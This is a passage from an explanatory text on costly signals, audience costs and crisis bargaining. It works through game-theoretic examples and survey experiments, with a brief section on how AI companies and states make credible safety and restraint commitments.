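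Fearon found that senders never bluff, and he expected this to hold even if a sunk-cost signal had some military value. It fails here because a resolved claimant has to pay for every extra soldier, unlike a sender that raises its own penalty for backing down. The claimant therefore raises only as many soldiers as it needs to make the holder yield. The holder could stop the bluffing by raising a force of 0.28, but it does better to save the money and accept a two-in-three chance of losing the territory.

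Now suppose that a fight costs the claimant only 0.01. The holder faces a more dangerous opponent and raises a force of 0.25. Nobody bluffs, but the risk of war is real:

| Claimant's value for the territory | Force it raises | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.36 | none | the holder keeps the territory |
| 0.36 to 0.55 | 0.05 to 0.12 | war |
| Above 0.55 | 0.50 | the holder gives up the territory |

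War occurs in 19 per cent of cases. With pure sunk costs or tied hands, a sender with more at stake is at least as likely to end up at war as one with less at stake. But here the claimants that want the territory most avoid war, because they are willing to pay for an army so large that the holder won't resist.

A claimant that values the territory at 0.5 belongs to the middle group. An army large enough to make the holder yield would cost it everything it stood to gain. If it instead raises 0.10 and attacks, it has a 29 per cent chance of winning and an expected payoff of about 0.03. The holder can work out from the size of the army exactly how much the claimant values the territory, but with a force of 0.25 it still prefers fighting to surrendering. That force is too small to deter this claimant. If the holder had known the claimant's valuation at the outset, it would have raised 0.37 and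 the claimant would not have attacked.

So a small mobilization can signal a greater risk of attack than a large one. A holder that sees a force of 0.10 should expect an attack, while a force of 0.50 leads it to surrender peacefully. In the model, the two sides cannot compromise once the armies are in place, even though both would gain by it. Slantchev acknowledged this and left a fuller account of the bargaining to later work.

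### Removing the option to retreat

A sender that destroys its means of retreat cannot back down, whereas one that only faces a penalty for backing down can still choose to accept the penalty. When some of Hernán Cortés's men wanted to abandon the invasion of Mexico and return to Cuba, he had nine of his twelve ships run aground and stripped of their sails and guns. He told the men that beetles had made the ships unseaworthy.

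This tactic is attractive because nobody has to wonder whether the penalty is large enough. As Slantchev explains, a resolved sender loses nothing by giving up an option it never meant to use. An unresolved sender can do the same, and the receiver must then treat it as resolved even while suspecting that it isn't. This helps some unresolved senders, for which a sunk-cost signal would not have been worthwhile. It also makes war more likely, because those senders can no longer concede when the receiver resists. In the earlier example, the risk of war is 36 per cent, the same as with tied hands.

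Schelling described a less absolute tactic, the threat that leaves something to chance. The sender takes a step that might start a war by accident, even if the sender would never start one deliberately. During the Berlin airlift of 1948–49, Soviet fighters flew dangerously close to the transport planes supplying the city. One British plane crashed after such an approach, killing everyone on board. The British then sent escorts with orders to shoot at anything that threatened the transports. The Soviets would have risked losing planes and having to retaliate if they had continued, and they stopped.

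This kind of threat makes the most sense between nuclear powers, where neither side would rationally choose war. If some senders would fight by choice, Slantchev finds that no sender in the model creates a partial risk of war. A resolved sender would make war certain if the receiver resists, so a sender that creates a smaller risk reveals that it is unresolved. Unresolved senders with enough at stake therefore make war certain too.

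As the danger of an accident grows, retreat becomes more attractive because it ends the danger, whereas a growing audience cost makes retreat less attractive. A sender facing such danger shows its resolve by passing up chances to retreat.

The sender may not know how much danger it is creating. Kennedy saw the blockade as a careful, limited step. He did not know that some of the missiles in Cuba were already operational, or that Soviet commanders on the island had tactical nuclear weapons. Khrushchev knew both, and Slantchev concludes that the blockade therefore put far more pressure on him than Kennedy realized.

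There is little evidence that governments use either tactic often. Slantchev cites a study of crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who expected to find many burned bridges but found no clear case. Leaders usually try to keep their options open and to limit the dangers they share with an opponent. A burned bridge is also useless as a signal, and very dangerous, if the opponent doesn't notice it.

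### Promises by states and AI companies

The same cost components can support a promise to cooperate or to hold back. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, modelled a state that incurs an entry cost to join an institution and a penalty if it later breaks the rules. Suppose cheating brings a member 10, less a penalty of 4, for a net gain of 6. If cooperation brings a reliable member 8 and an unreliable one 3, the reliable member will cooperate and the unreliable one will cheat.

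An entry cost between 6 and 8 keeps out only the unreliable states. At 2, unreliable states can profit by joining and cheating, and at 9, even reliable states stay away. Raising the penalty for cheating from 4 to 5 widens the workable range to 5–8. Without a penalty, even reliable states would cheat, so this institution needs both the entry cost and the penalty.

In 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied Quek's four categories to artificial intelligence in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They classify public commitments to test AI models as tied hands and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. They treat continuing verification of AI systems as an installment cost, and investment in models whose workings people can interpret as a reducible cost. One of their case studies, on companies,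 discusses the "system card" that OpenAI published with GPT-4 and Anthropic's decision to delay releasing its chatbot, Claude.

They use the categories more loosely than Quek does. They define a costly signal as one for which the sender incurs a cost if it breaks its word, which fits tied hands but not sunk costs. Spending on interpretable models is a reducible cost only if a company recovers more of it by keeping its promise. If the company recovers just as much either way, the spending gives it no extra reason to keep its promise.

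CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments and that some signals are unintentional. For instance, the American government's support for "democratic AI" could alienate partners that do not share its values and expose it to charges of hypocrisy.

A company that pledges to pause dangerous AI development promises to bear a future cost, but it can back out later, as with an installment it can stop paying. Anthropic made such a pledge and later dropped it. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* gave the reason that pausing was futile while competitors were "blazing ahead". Any damage to its reputation that the company expected was not enough to make it keep the pledge.

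An actual pause is better evidence, because the time already lost is a sunk cost. When OpenAI paused in August 2026, Toner, a former board member, called it a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Axios noted that nothing guaranteed OpenAI or Anthropic would take enough time before releasing new models. The rest of the pause was still an installment cost, which OpenAI could avoid by ending the pause early.

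Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, considered a much harder promise, that the United States would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten its rivals' survival. They argue that sunk and installment costs would fail, because an aggressive government has more to gain from being trusted than a restrained one does and would bear them just as readily. A penalty for breaking the promise could work in principle, but one that looks heavy today might seem trivial once the government has overwhelming power, and its leaders or their aims might have changed by then.

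They see more promise in placing assets in escrow, which the United States would forfeit if it broke its word. They call this a reducible cost, but it works more like the club's bond, because the government would get the assets back by leaving its rivals alone. They also discuss making the abuse technically impossible, which resembles burning a bridge. Rivals would then need proof that the known AI systems could not be used against them and that no secret ones existed.

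The main signals break down as follows:

| Signal | Components | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear base in an allied country | Construction is sunk; upkeep is an installment cost | The sender stops paying for the upkeep |
| Publicly announced blockade | Sunk, installment and audience costs; risk of a clash | The sender misjudges the danger it creates |
| Shelters, evacuations, hospital preparations | Reducible cost | The sender fights when it would otherwise have conceded |
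| Mobilizing troops | Sunk cost; better odds of winning | Bluffs succeed, or the force is too small to make the other side yield |
| Burning a bridge | Loss of the option to retreat | The receiver does not notice, or is determined to fight |
| Dangerous manoeuvres | Shared risk of an accident | The accident happens, or the receiver shifts the risk back |
| Joining an institution | Entry cost is sunk; penalty ties hands | Entry is too cheap to exclude cheats or too expensive for reliable members |
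| Company's pledge to pause | Promised future cost, backed by reputation | The company drops the pledge when rivals keep going |

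## Using signals when the terms can be negotiated

In the games so far, a defender that faced a challenge could only give up the whole prize or fight for it. But parties can often divide what they want, such as land, money or time in a shared hall, and make each other offers. A penalty for backing down then also affects how much the other side has to offer, and a bluffer can accept a better offer as easily as a resolved party can.

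The political scientists Ahmer Tarar and Bahar Leventoğlu studied this problem in several papers. *Public Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (2009) showed that a public commitment can extract concessions even when neither side has private information, so there is nothing to signal. *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises* (2008) added private information to the same model.

### How a commitment becomes leverage

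A and B can again split a $100 prize or fight over it, with even odds and a cost of $20 each. A fight is worth $30 to each side, and for now both know it. Tarar and Leventoğlu's model allows offers and counteroffers, but if the parties are impatient enough, whoever makes the first offer keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. If A goes first, it offers B $30, and B accepts.

Now suppose B's leader first promises the public a minimum share and will personally lose the equivalent of $2 for every dollar by which a settlement falls short. In the model, he faces no penalty if B fights, because he has not settled for less than he promised. Let *w* be the value of a fight to B, *t* the promised minimum and *a* the penalty per dollar of shortfall. The leader accepts a share *y* below *t* only if *y* − *a*(*t* − *y*) is at least *w*, so the smallest share he will accept is (*w* + *at*)/(1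 + *a*).

If he promises $45, he will accept (30 + 2 × 45)/3 = $40. That share costs him a penalty of $10, which leaves him with the same $30 that a fight is worth. Other promises work out as follows:

| Promised minimum | A's offer to B | Leader's penalty | Leader's net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 or less | $30 | 0 | $30 |
| $45 | $40 | $10 | $30 |
| $60 | $50 | $20 | $30 |
| $90 | $70 | $40 | $30 |
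| Above $90 | none that B accepts, so they fight | 0 | $30 |

At $90, A keeps only $30, which is what it would get from a fight. Any higher promise eliminates every settlement that both sides could accept.

A offers just enough to prevent a fight, so the leader's own payoff never changes and the gain goes to his country. Tarar and Leventoğlu assume that an indifferent leader will choose the promise that brings his country the most, which here is $90. In this case, a negotiator who both kept the proceeds and paid the penalty would have no reason to make any promise. The penalty also works differently in Fearon's game, where senders who tie their hands never pay it.

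Tarar and Leventoğlu illustrate leverage with the Fashoda crisis of 1898, in which Britain demanded that French troops leave a fort on the upper Nile. British leaders published the diplomatic dispatches and declared that they would not compromise. The French ambassador in London reported that the British government was cutting itself off from all retreat, and France withdrew. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy rejected a general's prediction that the Soviet Union would not respond to an attack on Cuba. He thought Soviet leaders could not let an attack pass "after all their statements".

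Tarar and Leventoğlu argue that in both cases the public statements coerced the other side but gave it little information about how resolved the speaker had been beforehand. They call the cases suggestive rather than conclusive. The remarks would also fit lock-in in the basic game.

Statistical work on real crises supports the idea of leverage. *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes* estimates that audience costs strengthen a state's bargaining position and can be so large that its leader might prefer war to concessions. According to *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, a country with higher audience costs is more willing to start disputes because its opponent is more likely to back down. But higher costs in every country would bring more peace, because countries would be less likely to start disputes with one another.

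### When both sides commit

Suppose that A and B each promise their own public at least $60 of the $100. At least one of them must break its promise if they are to settle. Whether they can still do so depends on the size of the penalty:

| Penalty per missing dollar | Least that each side accepts | Possible shares for A | Each side's net payoff from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30 | $30 to $70 | $50 |
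| $0.50 | $40 | $40 to $60 | $45 |
| $1 | $45 | $45 to $55 | $40 |
| $2 | $50 | $50 only | $30 |
| $3 | $52.50 | none | $20, so they fight |

The highest penalty that leaves room for a deal is $2 per missing dollar. The two promises add up to $120, which is $20 more than there is to share, so any split in which both sides fall short costs them a combined 20*a* in penalties. They save $40 by not fighting, and a deal is possible only if the penalties don't exceed that amount.

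The room for a deal shrinks when fighting is cheap. If a fight cost each side only $5, avoiding it would save them $10 in total, and any penalty above $0.50 per missing dollar would cause a fight. Such a fight can happen even when both sides know everything about each other.

Penalties can also cancel out the benefit of a deal. With a penalty of $2, an even split leaves each leader no better off than a fight would. Unless the penalties go to someone who can use them, they waste as much money as fighting would have.

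### Why a resolved party cannot prove its resolve and still settle

In the version of the example where only B knows whether a fight costs it $20 or $5, an unresolved B will accept $30, while a resolved B needs $45. Without any promises, A does best to offer $30 and run a 25 per cent risk that B is resolved and fights.

Suppose only a resolved B promises its public $60, again with a penalty of $2 per missing dollar. A would infer from the promise that B is resolved and offer (45 + 120)/3 = $55. But an unresolved B that made the same promise would also receive $55. After a penalty of $10 it would have $45, more than the $30 it gets if A knows it is unresolved. So an unresolved B makes the promise too, and A can no longer infer from it that B is resolved.

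The same happens with any promise that leaves room for a settlement. To stop the bluffer from making the same promise, a resolved B has to promise more than $82.50. It then needs a share of more than $70. A would rather fight than pay that much, so they fight even though A has learned that B is resolved. Tarar and Leventoğlu conclude that when commitments fully separate the two types, the risk of war is at least as high as it would be without commitments. The two sides also don't reach any agreement that they would otherwise have missed.

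A larger promise does not even reliably indicate greater resolve. In one such equilibrium, an unresolved B promises $90 and settles for $70, while a resolved B promises $83 and fights.

In Fearon's game, a bluffer whose bluff is called loses the whole prize and pays the penalty. Here, A responds to a believable promise by offering terms that a resolved B would accept, so a bluffer can accept the offer without being tested. Tying hands lowered the risk of war in the worked example of the basic game, but the separating promises here do not.

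This result depends on A keeping the whole gain from a settlement. Trager (2024), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, argues that a larger demand can make a state look more resolved to fight for better terms. One condition is that both sides share the gain from avoiding war, which tends to happen when the prize is only partly divisible or when the terms emerge from bargaining. A party that expects to gain by settling risks that gain when it demands more, and an unresolved party has more to lose from a fight.

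### How a moderate commitment can prevent a fight

A commitment can prevent a fight even if it reveals nothing. Suppose B promises $45 whether or not it is resolved. A learns nothing from this, so it still puts the chance that B is resolved at 25 per cent. But an unresolved B now needs $40 instead of $30, while a resolved B still needs $45.

If A offers $40, it keeps $60 three quarters of the time and otherwise ends up in a fight worth $30 to it, for an average of $52.50. If it offers $45, it keeps $55 for certain. A therefore offers $45, and both types accept, so there is no fight. Without the promise, the $40 offer would have been worth $60 on average, and A would have risked a fight.

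The promise works by making the gamble less profitable for A. Without the promise, A gambles whenever it thinks the chance that B is resolved is below 37.5 per cent. A promise of $45 lowers that threshold to about 17 per cent. If A's estimate is lower still, no moderate promise at this penalty rate prevents the fight.

In the peaceful outcome, A's average payoff falls by $5, while an unresolved B gains $15 and a resolved B gets $45, the same as it would expect from a fight. The combined payoff rises from $93.75 to $100 because nobody fights. The outcome also depends on how A would interpret promises that B never makes in equilibrium. If A took a slightly different promise as proof of resolve, an unresolved B might make that one instead.

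B can reveal some information in this situation. Suppose that a resolved B occasionally promises $50 instead of $45. A recognizes that B is resolved and offers $48.33. An unresolved B has no reason to copy the promise, because it would net only the $45 it already gets. Tarar and Leventoğlu stress that peace doesn't depend on this information, since A was already making an offer that satisfies everyone.

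Tarar and Leventoğlu (2013), in *Limited Audience Costs in International Crises*, found that audience costs can reduce the risk of war even when the penalty is too small to create a commitment to fight. In the basic game, by contrast, a penalty well below the required minimum made almost no difference.

### An experiment with penalties at trial

Tarar and Leventoğlu's penalty cannot separate bluffers from resolved leaders because it is no larger for a bluffer than for a resolved leader who accepts the same share. A penalty that applies when talks fail, and is larger for the party with the weaker case, might work better. Guerra, Lavie and Turrini (2025), in *Information-Signaling in Pre-Trial Bargaining*, tested such a penalty in an online experiment with 2,041 people in Britain.

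A seller and a buyer are disputing a defective phone. The seller knows whether the defect is worth 50 or 150 points, while the buyer knows only that it has a two-in-three chance of being worth 150. A seller with a 50-point defect has the stronger case, because it owes less. The seller makes one offer, and the buyer accepts it or goes to trial. At trial, the seller pays the full value of the defect, and each side also pays 30 points in costs.

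In some groups, the seller could attach a penalty to the offer. If the buyer then went to trial, the seller would pay the value of the defect a second time, to a research fund. With the penalty, a rejected offer would cost a strong seller 130 instead of 80, and a weak seller 330 instead of 180. The buyer saw whether the penalty was available and whether the seller had used it, but received none of the money. Each participant played 12 rounds in one role and knew that the opponent was a computer program.

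In theory, weak sellers offer 120, which is what the buyer would net from taking them to trial, and strong sellers offer 20. Buyers have to reject many of the low offers, or weak sellers would bluff by making them too. Without the penalty, buyers can accept only 37.5 per cent of low offers before bluffing becomes profitable. The penalty makes a failed bluff much more expensive, so buyers can accept about 68 per cent.

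Strong sellers used the penalty in 31.8 per cent of rounds and weak sellers in 24.0 per cent. The theory predicts a larger difference, with strong sellers always using it and weak sellers never using it. At the observed rates, a buyer who sees the penalty should raise the estimated chance that the seller is strong from 33 to only about 40 per cent, ignoring any information from the size of the offer.

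Strong sellers had little to gain from the penalty. Under the programmed buyer's rule, a strong seller who offered 20 would pay an expected 57.5 points in total without the penalty and 55.5 with it. At the most common offer, 50, the penalty raised the expected cost from about 66 to 70. Strong sellers who used the penalty offered 52 on average, which means many of them raised their own expected cost by using it.

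The effects on settlement were mixed:

| | Penalty unavailable | Penalty available |
|---|---|---|
| Strong sellers' disputes that went to trial | 54% | 45% |
| Weak sellers' disputes that went to trial | 30% | 26% |
| Human buyers who accepted an offer of 20 | 13.9% | 19.4% |
| Human buyers who accepted an offer of 120 | 92% | 86% |

The drop in trials comes from the groups in which people played the sellers. The buyer in those groups was a program that followed the theoretical acceptance rates, so the result shows that sellers used the penalty often enough to reduce trials, but it doesn't show that real buyers would have believed them. Strong sellers earned no more with the penalty available, and weak sellers earned slightly less.

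Human buyers responded much less than predicted. Those in the second group always saw the penalty attached to offers of 20 and never to offers of 120. They accepted more of the low offers but fewer of the high ones, apparently because they distrusted a seller who could have used the penalty but did not. Guerra and colleagues call this "signal by omission". Since two thirds of the offers were high, the overall settlement rate fell from about 66 per cent to 64 per cent.

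The payoffs explain part of the buyers' caution. A trial brought the buyer either 20 or 120, so rejecting an offer of 20 could not leave a buyer worse off. Rejecting 120 is harder to justify, because no trial could bring more. The stakes were also small. The average payment was £1.62, including a £1.18 fee for taking part.

This kind of penalty would be risky in a longer negotiation because it makes a trial more expensive for the sender, whereas an audience cost makes settling more expensive. A strong seller who has attached the penalty would pay up to 130 to avoid a trial, and a buyer who could make a counteroffer might take advantage of that.

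### Choosing a commitment

A negotiator who wants leverage without a fight should commit to a minimum that a resolved party could plausibly insist on. In the example with private information and a penalty of $2 per missing dollar, any promise between $40 and $60 leads A to make an offer that both types accept. If the promise is below that range, A still gambles, and if it is above, the gamble becomes attractive again because A has much less to lose from a fight.

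The penalty must be large enough to affect the other side's offer. For a promise of $45, it must be at least $0.80 per missing dollar to prevent the fight. A heavier penalty also works when A is more confident that B is unresolved, but it leaves less room for a deal if A has also made a promise. The economist Özyurt found that the ability to create higher audience costs can harm a state's diplomacy when the prize is worth little compared with the cost of attacking, or when others already think the state is likely to be resolved.

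A limit on the total penalty lets each side back down from its promises. If a fight is worth $30 to each side and neither can lose more than $20 in penalties, neither will hold out for more than $50, so a deal is possible however much they have promised. If B might be resolved and need $45 even without a penalty, the limit can be at most $12.50. A forfeitable bond has such a limit because the sender can lose only the amount it posted. The limit also reduces B's leverage, since A never has to offer more than the value of a fight to B plus the limit. B has even less leverage if A can cancel the penalty, as with Schelling's house buyer, whose bet the seller could pay to cancel.

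Committing first can secure most of the gain. If B promises $80 with a penalty of $2 per missing dollar, it needs at least $63.33, which leaves A with at most $36.67. A still prefers that to a fight, but if A now promises its own public more than $40 at the same penalty rate, it will cause one. B may also have misjudged A. If a fight is really worth $45 to A, A will give up no more than $55, and B's promise has made a fight unavoidable. If B had waited, it could have seen A's commitment first, but it would have risked A taking most of the gain.

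People seem to use this advantage less often than they could. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, let participants commit themselves before a game in which one side proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it. Responders used early commitments to strengthen their position, but less than the theory predicted.

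## Measuring whether backing down is punished

If a leader's public doesn't mind empty threats, a public threat is only cheap talk. The theory of audience costs therefore depends on whether the public thinks worse of a leader who threatens and backs down than of one who never made the threat. The obvious test, looking at what happened to leaders who backed down in past crises, can give a badly wrong answer.

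### Why past crises mislead

In the worked example of the basic game, a historical record of the disputes would contain many small penalties and no large ones. With a penalty of 0.15 or more, 90 per cent of defenders signal, and all those that are then challenged fight. No defender incurs the penalty, although a third of the wars happen only because defenders fear it. With a penalty of 0.05, about 14 per cent of all disputes end with a defender backing down after a signal and incurring the penalty.

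In real disputes, the expected penalty for backing down affects which crises occur. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz pointed out in 2001 that leaders who expect heavy punishment are less likely to make a threat they might have to abandon. According to *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026), opponents may also give way before a dispute becomes a crisis if they expect the leader to be punished heavily for retreating. Researchers are therefore left mostly with crises in which the penalty was small or the opponent ignored it. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* recounts that some researchers call audience costs the "dark matter" of political science for this reason.

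Researchers can get around the problem by inferring the penalty from what governments do. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* treats a dispute as a repeated game of escalation and estimates a separate penalty for each country from its behaviour, instead of assuming that democracies have larger ones. However, the estimates depend on how well the game describes the dispute. If a government stands firm for a reason that the game leaves out, such as its reputation abroad, the estimated audience cost may be too high.

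### Comparing an empty threat with staying out

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided the selection problem by inventing a crisis and randomly varying how the leader behaved. Survey respondents read that one country had invaded another. In one version, the American president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to send troops to push the invader out if the attack continued, but did not send them. The United States does not fight in either version, so any difference in approval of the president must come from the empty threat.

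Tomz also varied the invader's type of government, motive and strength, and the American interests at stake, so that the result wouldn't depend on one imaginary crisis. Respondents thought less of the president who made the empty threat across a wide range of these conditions. The gap grew with escalation, which ran from words alone to displays and limited uses of force. This agrees with Fearon's 1994 model, in which backing down becomes more damaging as a public confrontation goes on.

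In early 2023, *The Generalizability of IR Experiments* repeated the comparison with about 2,000 Americans and found that the empty threat lowered approval by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale, a moderate effect of about a third of a standard deviation. *Audience Costs Among the British Public* surveyed 2,235 people in Britain and also found a penalty, although its size varied.

Tomz's comparison does not show whether the penalty outweighs the political damage from a war. Trager and Lynn Vavreck measured approval after every possible outcome and found that backing down could lower a president's approval more than a war the country failed to win. This is important evidence for the theory, because the penalty must be roughly that large to rule out bluffing in the basic game. But the finding covers only approval, and a leader may have many other reasons to fear a failed war.

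### Separating a broken word from an unpopular threat

A president who makes an empty threat first threatens to start a war and then fails to follow through, and people might dislike either. To separate the two, Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, added a third version of the story, in which the president makes the threat and carries it out. They called the approval a president loses by doing this, rather than staying out, a "belligerence cost". The inconsistency cost is the further approval lost by backing down instead of carrying out the threat.

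In Kertzer and Brutger's American sample, making an empty threat lowered a leader's approval by 1.36 points compared with staying out. Belligerence, or threatening force in the first place, accounted for 0.56 points of the drop, and inconsistency, or failing to follow through, accounted for 0.80. Kertzer and Brutger concluded that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency.

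The split matters because only the penalty for inconsistency ties a leader's hands. People who object to the threat itself will punish the leader whether or not the leader carries it out, so their disapproval is a sunk cost. It may discourage bluffers from making threats, but it gives a leader no extra reason to fight once the opponent has refused to yield.

*The Generalizability of IR Experiments* repeated this experiment too, in seven democracies, with about 2,000 people in each comparison. The changes in approval, again in points on a seven-point scale, were:

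| Sample | Backing down instead of staying out | Carrying out the threat instead of staying out | Backing down instead of carrying out the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.50 | −0.42 |
| Brazil | −0.87 | −0.07 | −0.79 |
| Israel | −0.75 | −0.55 | −0.20 |
| Japan | −0.65 | +0.08 | −0.73 |
| United States | −0.64 | +0.38 | −1.02 |
| Nigeria | −0.52 | +1.44 | −1.96 |
| India | −0.29 | +0.53 | −0.82 |
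| All seven | −0.66 | +0.19 | −0.85 |
| Kertzer and Brutger's Americans | −1.36 | −0.56 | −0.80 |

The public punished an empty threat in all seven countries. The small effect in India may partly reflect inattention, because Indian respondents more often failed the questions checking whether they had taken in the story.

The overall penalty in the first column is a poor measure of how tightly a threat ties a leader's hands. Germany's is the largest, but more than half of it comes from dislike of belligerence. Nigeria's is one of the smallest, even though Nigerians thought far less of a leader who backed down than of one who followed through. It is small because they also liked the leader who followed through much better than the one who stayed out.

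The American figures also show why the split is useful. The overall penalty in 2023 was less than half what Kertzer and Brutger had found, which on its own would look like a partial failure to replicate. The inconsistency cost was, if anything, a little higher than before, and the overall penalty fell because the reaction to belligerence changed from a punishment to a reward. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments* suggests that American involvement in the war in Ukraine may have made intervention more popular, although it could not test this.

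Much of the variation comes from differences between hawks, who favour using military force, and doves, who are reluctant to use it. Kertzer and Brutger found that doves punish belligerence and hawks reward it, and the seven-country data show the same pattern. On a five-point scale of hawkishness, the fitted results at the two ends are:

| | Most dovish | Most hawkish |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the threat instead of staying out | −0.46 | +0.90 |
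| Backing down instead of carrying out the threat | −0.39 | −1.35 |
| Backing down instead of staying out | −0.85 | −0.45 |

A leader who depends on hawks gains approval by making a threat and carrying it out, but by backing down loses more than three times as much approval as a leader who depends on doves would lose by doing the same. An opponent judging how firmly a leader is committed should therefore ask whose support the leader needs, because a national average may be misleading if the leader can safely ignore half the country.

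The third column of the country table still reflects both how much people value a kept promise and whether they want to intervene. The leader who backs down breaks a promise and keeps the troops at home, while the leader who follows through sends them. If most people in a country want to intervene, they will prefer the one who follows through even if they don't care about consistency. This could explain part of the very large figure for Nigeria.

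*Backing Out or Backing In* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) added the missing fourth case, a president who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it. Abraham Lincoln did something similar in 1861, when he said he would not invade the Southern states and authorized an attack in Virginia about two months later. The fourth case makes it possible to isolate the penalty for inconsistency.

Suppose that people give a president who promises to stay out, and does so, 4.5 points out of seven. They take off 0.3 for any threat, add 0.5 for sending troops, and take off 0.8 for a broken word. The scores are then:

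| | Keeps troops at home | Sends troops |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to stay out | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Threatened to send troops | 3.4 | 4.7 |

Tomz's comparison gives a penalty of 4.5 − 3.4 = 1.1, which includes the dislike of threats. Kertzer and Brutger's inconsistency cost is 4.7 − 3.4 = 1.3, which includes the liking for intervention. We can recover the true figure by adding the scores of the two presidents who kept their word, subtracting those of the two who broke it, and halving the result: (4.5 + 4.7 − 3.4 − 4.2)/2 = 0.8. The other effects cancel because each pair contains one threat and one use of force. This assumes that the effects are additive, which they might not be if, for example, people forgive a broken promise more easily when the war is popular.

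Levy and colleagues surveyed 2,226 people, about 370 for each version of the story. The president lost support for breaking either kind of commitment, but lost more for backing out of a threat than for breaking a promise to stay out. Worry about whether others would believe future American promises helped explain the loss of support in both cases. These results suggest that people care about consistency and are not only reacting to the use of force.

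### Excuses and competence

Leaders who back down usually give a reason. In a 2012 experiment, the political scientists Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz tested whether a president could escape punishment by saying that new information had changed the situation. Levy and colleagues report that this excuse reduced the penalty, and they found the same in their own experiment, which included it in two of six versions. The excuse helped a president who backed out of a threat more than one who broke a promise to stay out. Respondents even rewarded the president for abandoning the threat.

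Leaders who back down may be able to soften the punishment without citing any facts. *Is There a Trump Effect*, a 2019 study, found that Americans across party lines punished Donald Trump, Barack Obama and an unnamed president for empty threats. But the presidents could reduce the damage by saying that backing down was in America's interest, which almost any leader could claim.

This is a serious problem for the theory, because a bluffer can use the same excuse as a leader whose circumstances have really changed. In the worked example, an excuse that cut the largest possible penalty from 0.15 to 0.05 would bring back the bluffs and raise the share of disputes ending in war from 36 to 44 per cent. An opponent who expected such an excuse would have good reason to test the threat.

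However, the experiments may exaggerate how well excuses work. Respondents read the president's explanation in a short story in which no one disputes it. In a real crisis, opposition politicians could ask why the new information arrived just after the foreign adversary had refused to yield. Governments may also want more than their own explanation to justify backing down. Todd Allee and Paul Huth found in 2006 that leaders use rulings by international courts as cover for concessions that would damage them politically if made voluntarily.

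Excuses would work especially well if the public mainly cared whether the leader was competent. Nomikos and Sambanis argue in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs* (2019) that perceived incompetence accounts for the larger part of the penalty, and that earlier experiments used scenarios that confused it with concern for the nation's reputation. A president who threatens an invader and then watches the invasion succeed has both broken a promise and visibly misjudged the situation. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), written by one of the two researchers for Duck of Minerva, connects this finding with North Korea, which went on developing nuclear weapons despite American threats.

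Other evidence suggests that competence matters less. In Tomz's survey, 72 per cent of respondents said they disapproved because the president had said one thing and done another. Leaving out those who also thought the president had misread the situation lowers the figure only to 61 per cent. Levy and colleagues likewise found that judgements of competence had a limited and uneven effect. But people don't always know why they disapprove of someone, so the reasons they give can't establish how much competence matters.

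A penalty for incompetence can tie a leader's hands just as a penalty for dishonesty can, provided that the leader incurs it by backing down and avoids it by fighting. But a leader who backs down can escape the penalty by convincing people that the retreat was wise, and one who fights and loses may look just as incompetent as one who backs down. As the earlier calculations showed, a penalty that also follows defeat does less to make a threat believable.

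### Audiences in autocracies and abroad

Fearon argued in 1994 that democracies have higher audience costs than autocracies and can therefore signal their intentions better. One reason is that voters can remove a leader. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, add that people cannot punish a failure they never hear about, so the argument also depends on a free press.

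The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that most kinds of autocracy can generate audience costs as high as those of democracies. Jessica Chen Weiss has argued that the Chinese government can create audience costs by allowing nationalist protests, because the protesters may turn against the government if it backs down.

Takei and colleagues cite survey experiments in China by Li and Chen (2021), Quek and Johnston (2018), and Weiss and Dafoe (2019), and one in Russia by Smetana (2025). These suggest that people in autocracies also disapprove of leaders who back down. It is less clear how much that disapproval hurts a ruler who faces no competitive elections. Some respondents may also hesitate to criticize their government in a survey, which would make the measured penalty smaller than the real one.

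A penalty can make a threat believable only if the opponent knows about it. In October 2025, Takei and colleagues tested whether opponents recognize this penalty by putting 1,404 Americans in the opponent's position. Respondents read about a dispute between the United States and a fictional Country A over an American military base in a neighbouring country. In some versions, Country A's leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing. In others, the leader made no threat and did nothing. Respondents then estimated whether the people of Country A approved of how their leader handled the situation.

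The share of respondents who thought Country A's people approved was 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat. The drop was 27.1 points when Country A was a democracy and 30.0 points when it was a dictatorship, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the respondents expected the public to punish an empty threat, but they did not expect a democracy's public to punish it more. If governments think the same way, democracies would have no special advantage in making threats, even if their leaders are punished more for backing down.

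The experiment shows that people can work out that a penalty exists when asked. A government in a crisis would have to think of the question unprompted and know roughly how large the penalty is. Whether this knowledge changes how the opponent responds to a threat is a separate matter.

### The historical case against audience costs

Survey experiments can show that people would disapprove of an empty threat without showing that governments ever make use of that disapproval. Some of the strongest criticism of the theory comes from scholars who looked for its effects in actual crises and found very little.

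In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued that audience costs had not played a part in any crisis since 1945. Leaders seldom make the clear threats the theory requires. They are usually vague about what would make them act, when and how, so they can back down without obviously breaking their word. In Snyder and Borghard's view, the public cares much more about the policy itself and about national honour than about whether the leader made an explicit threat.

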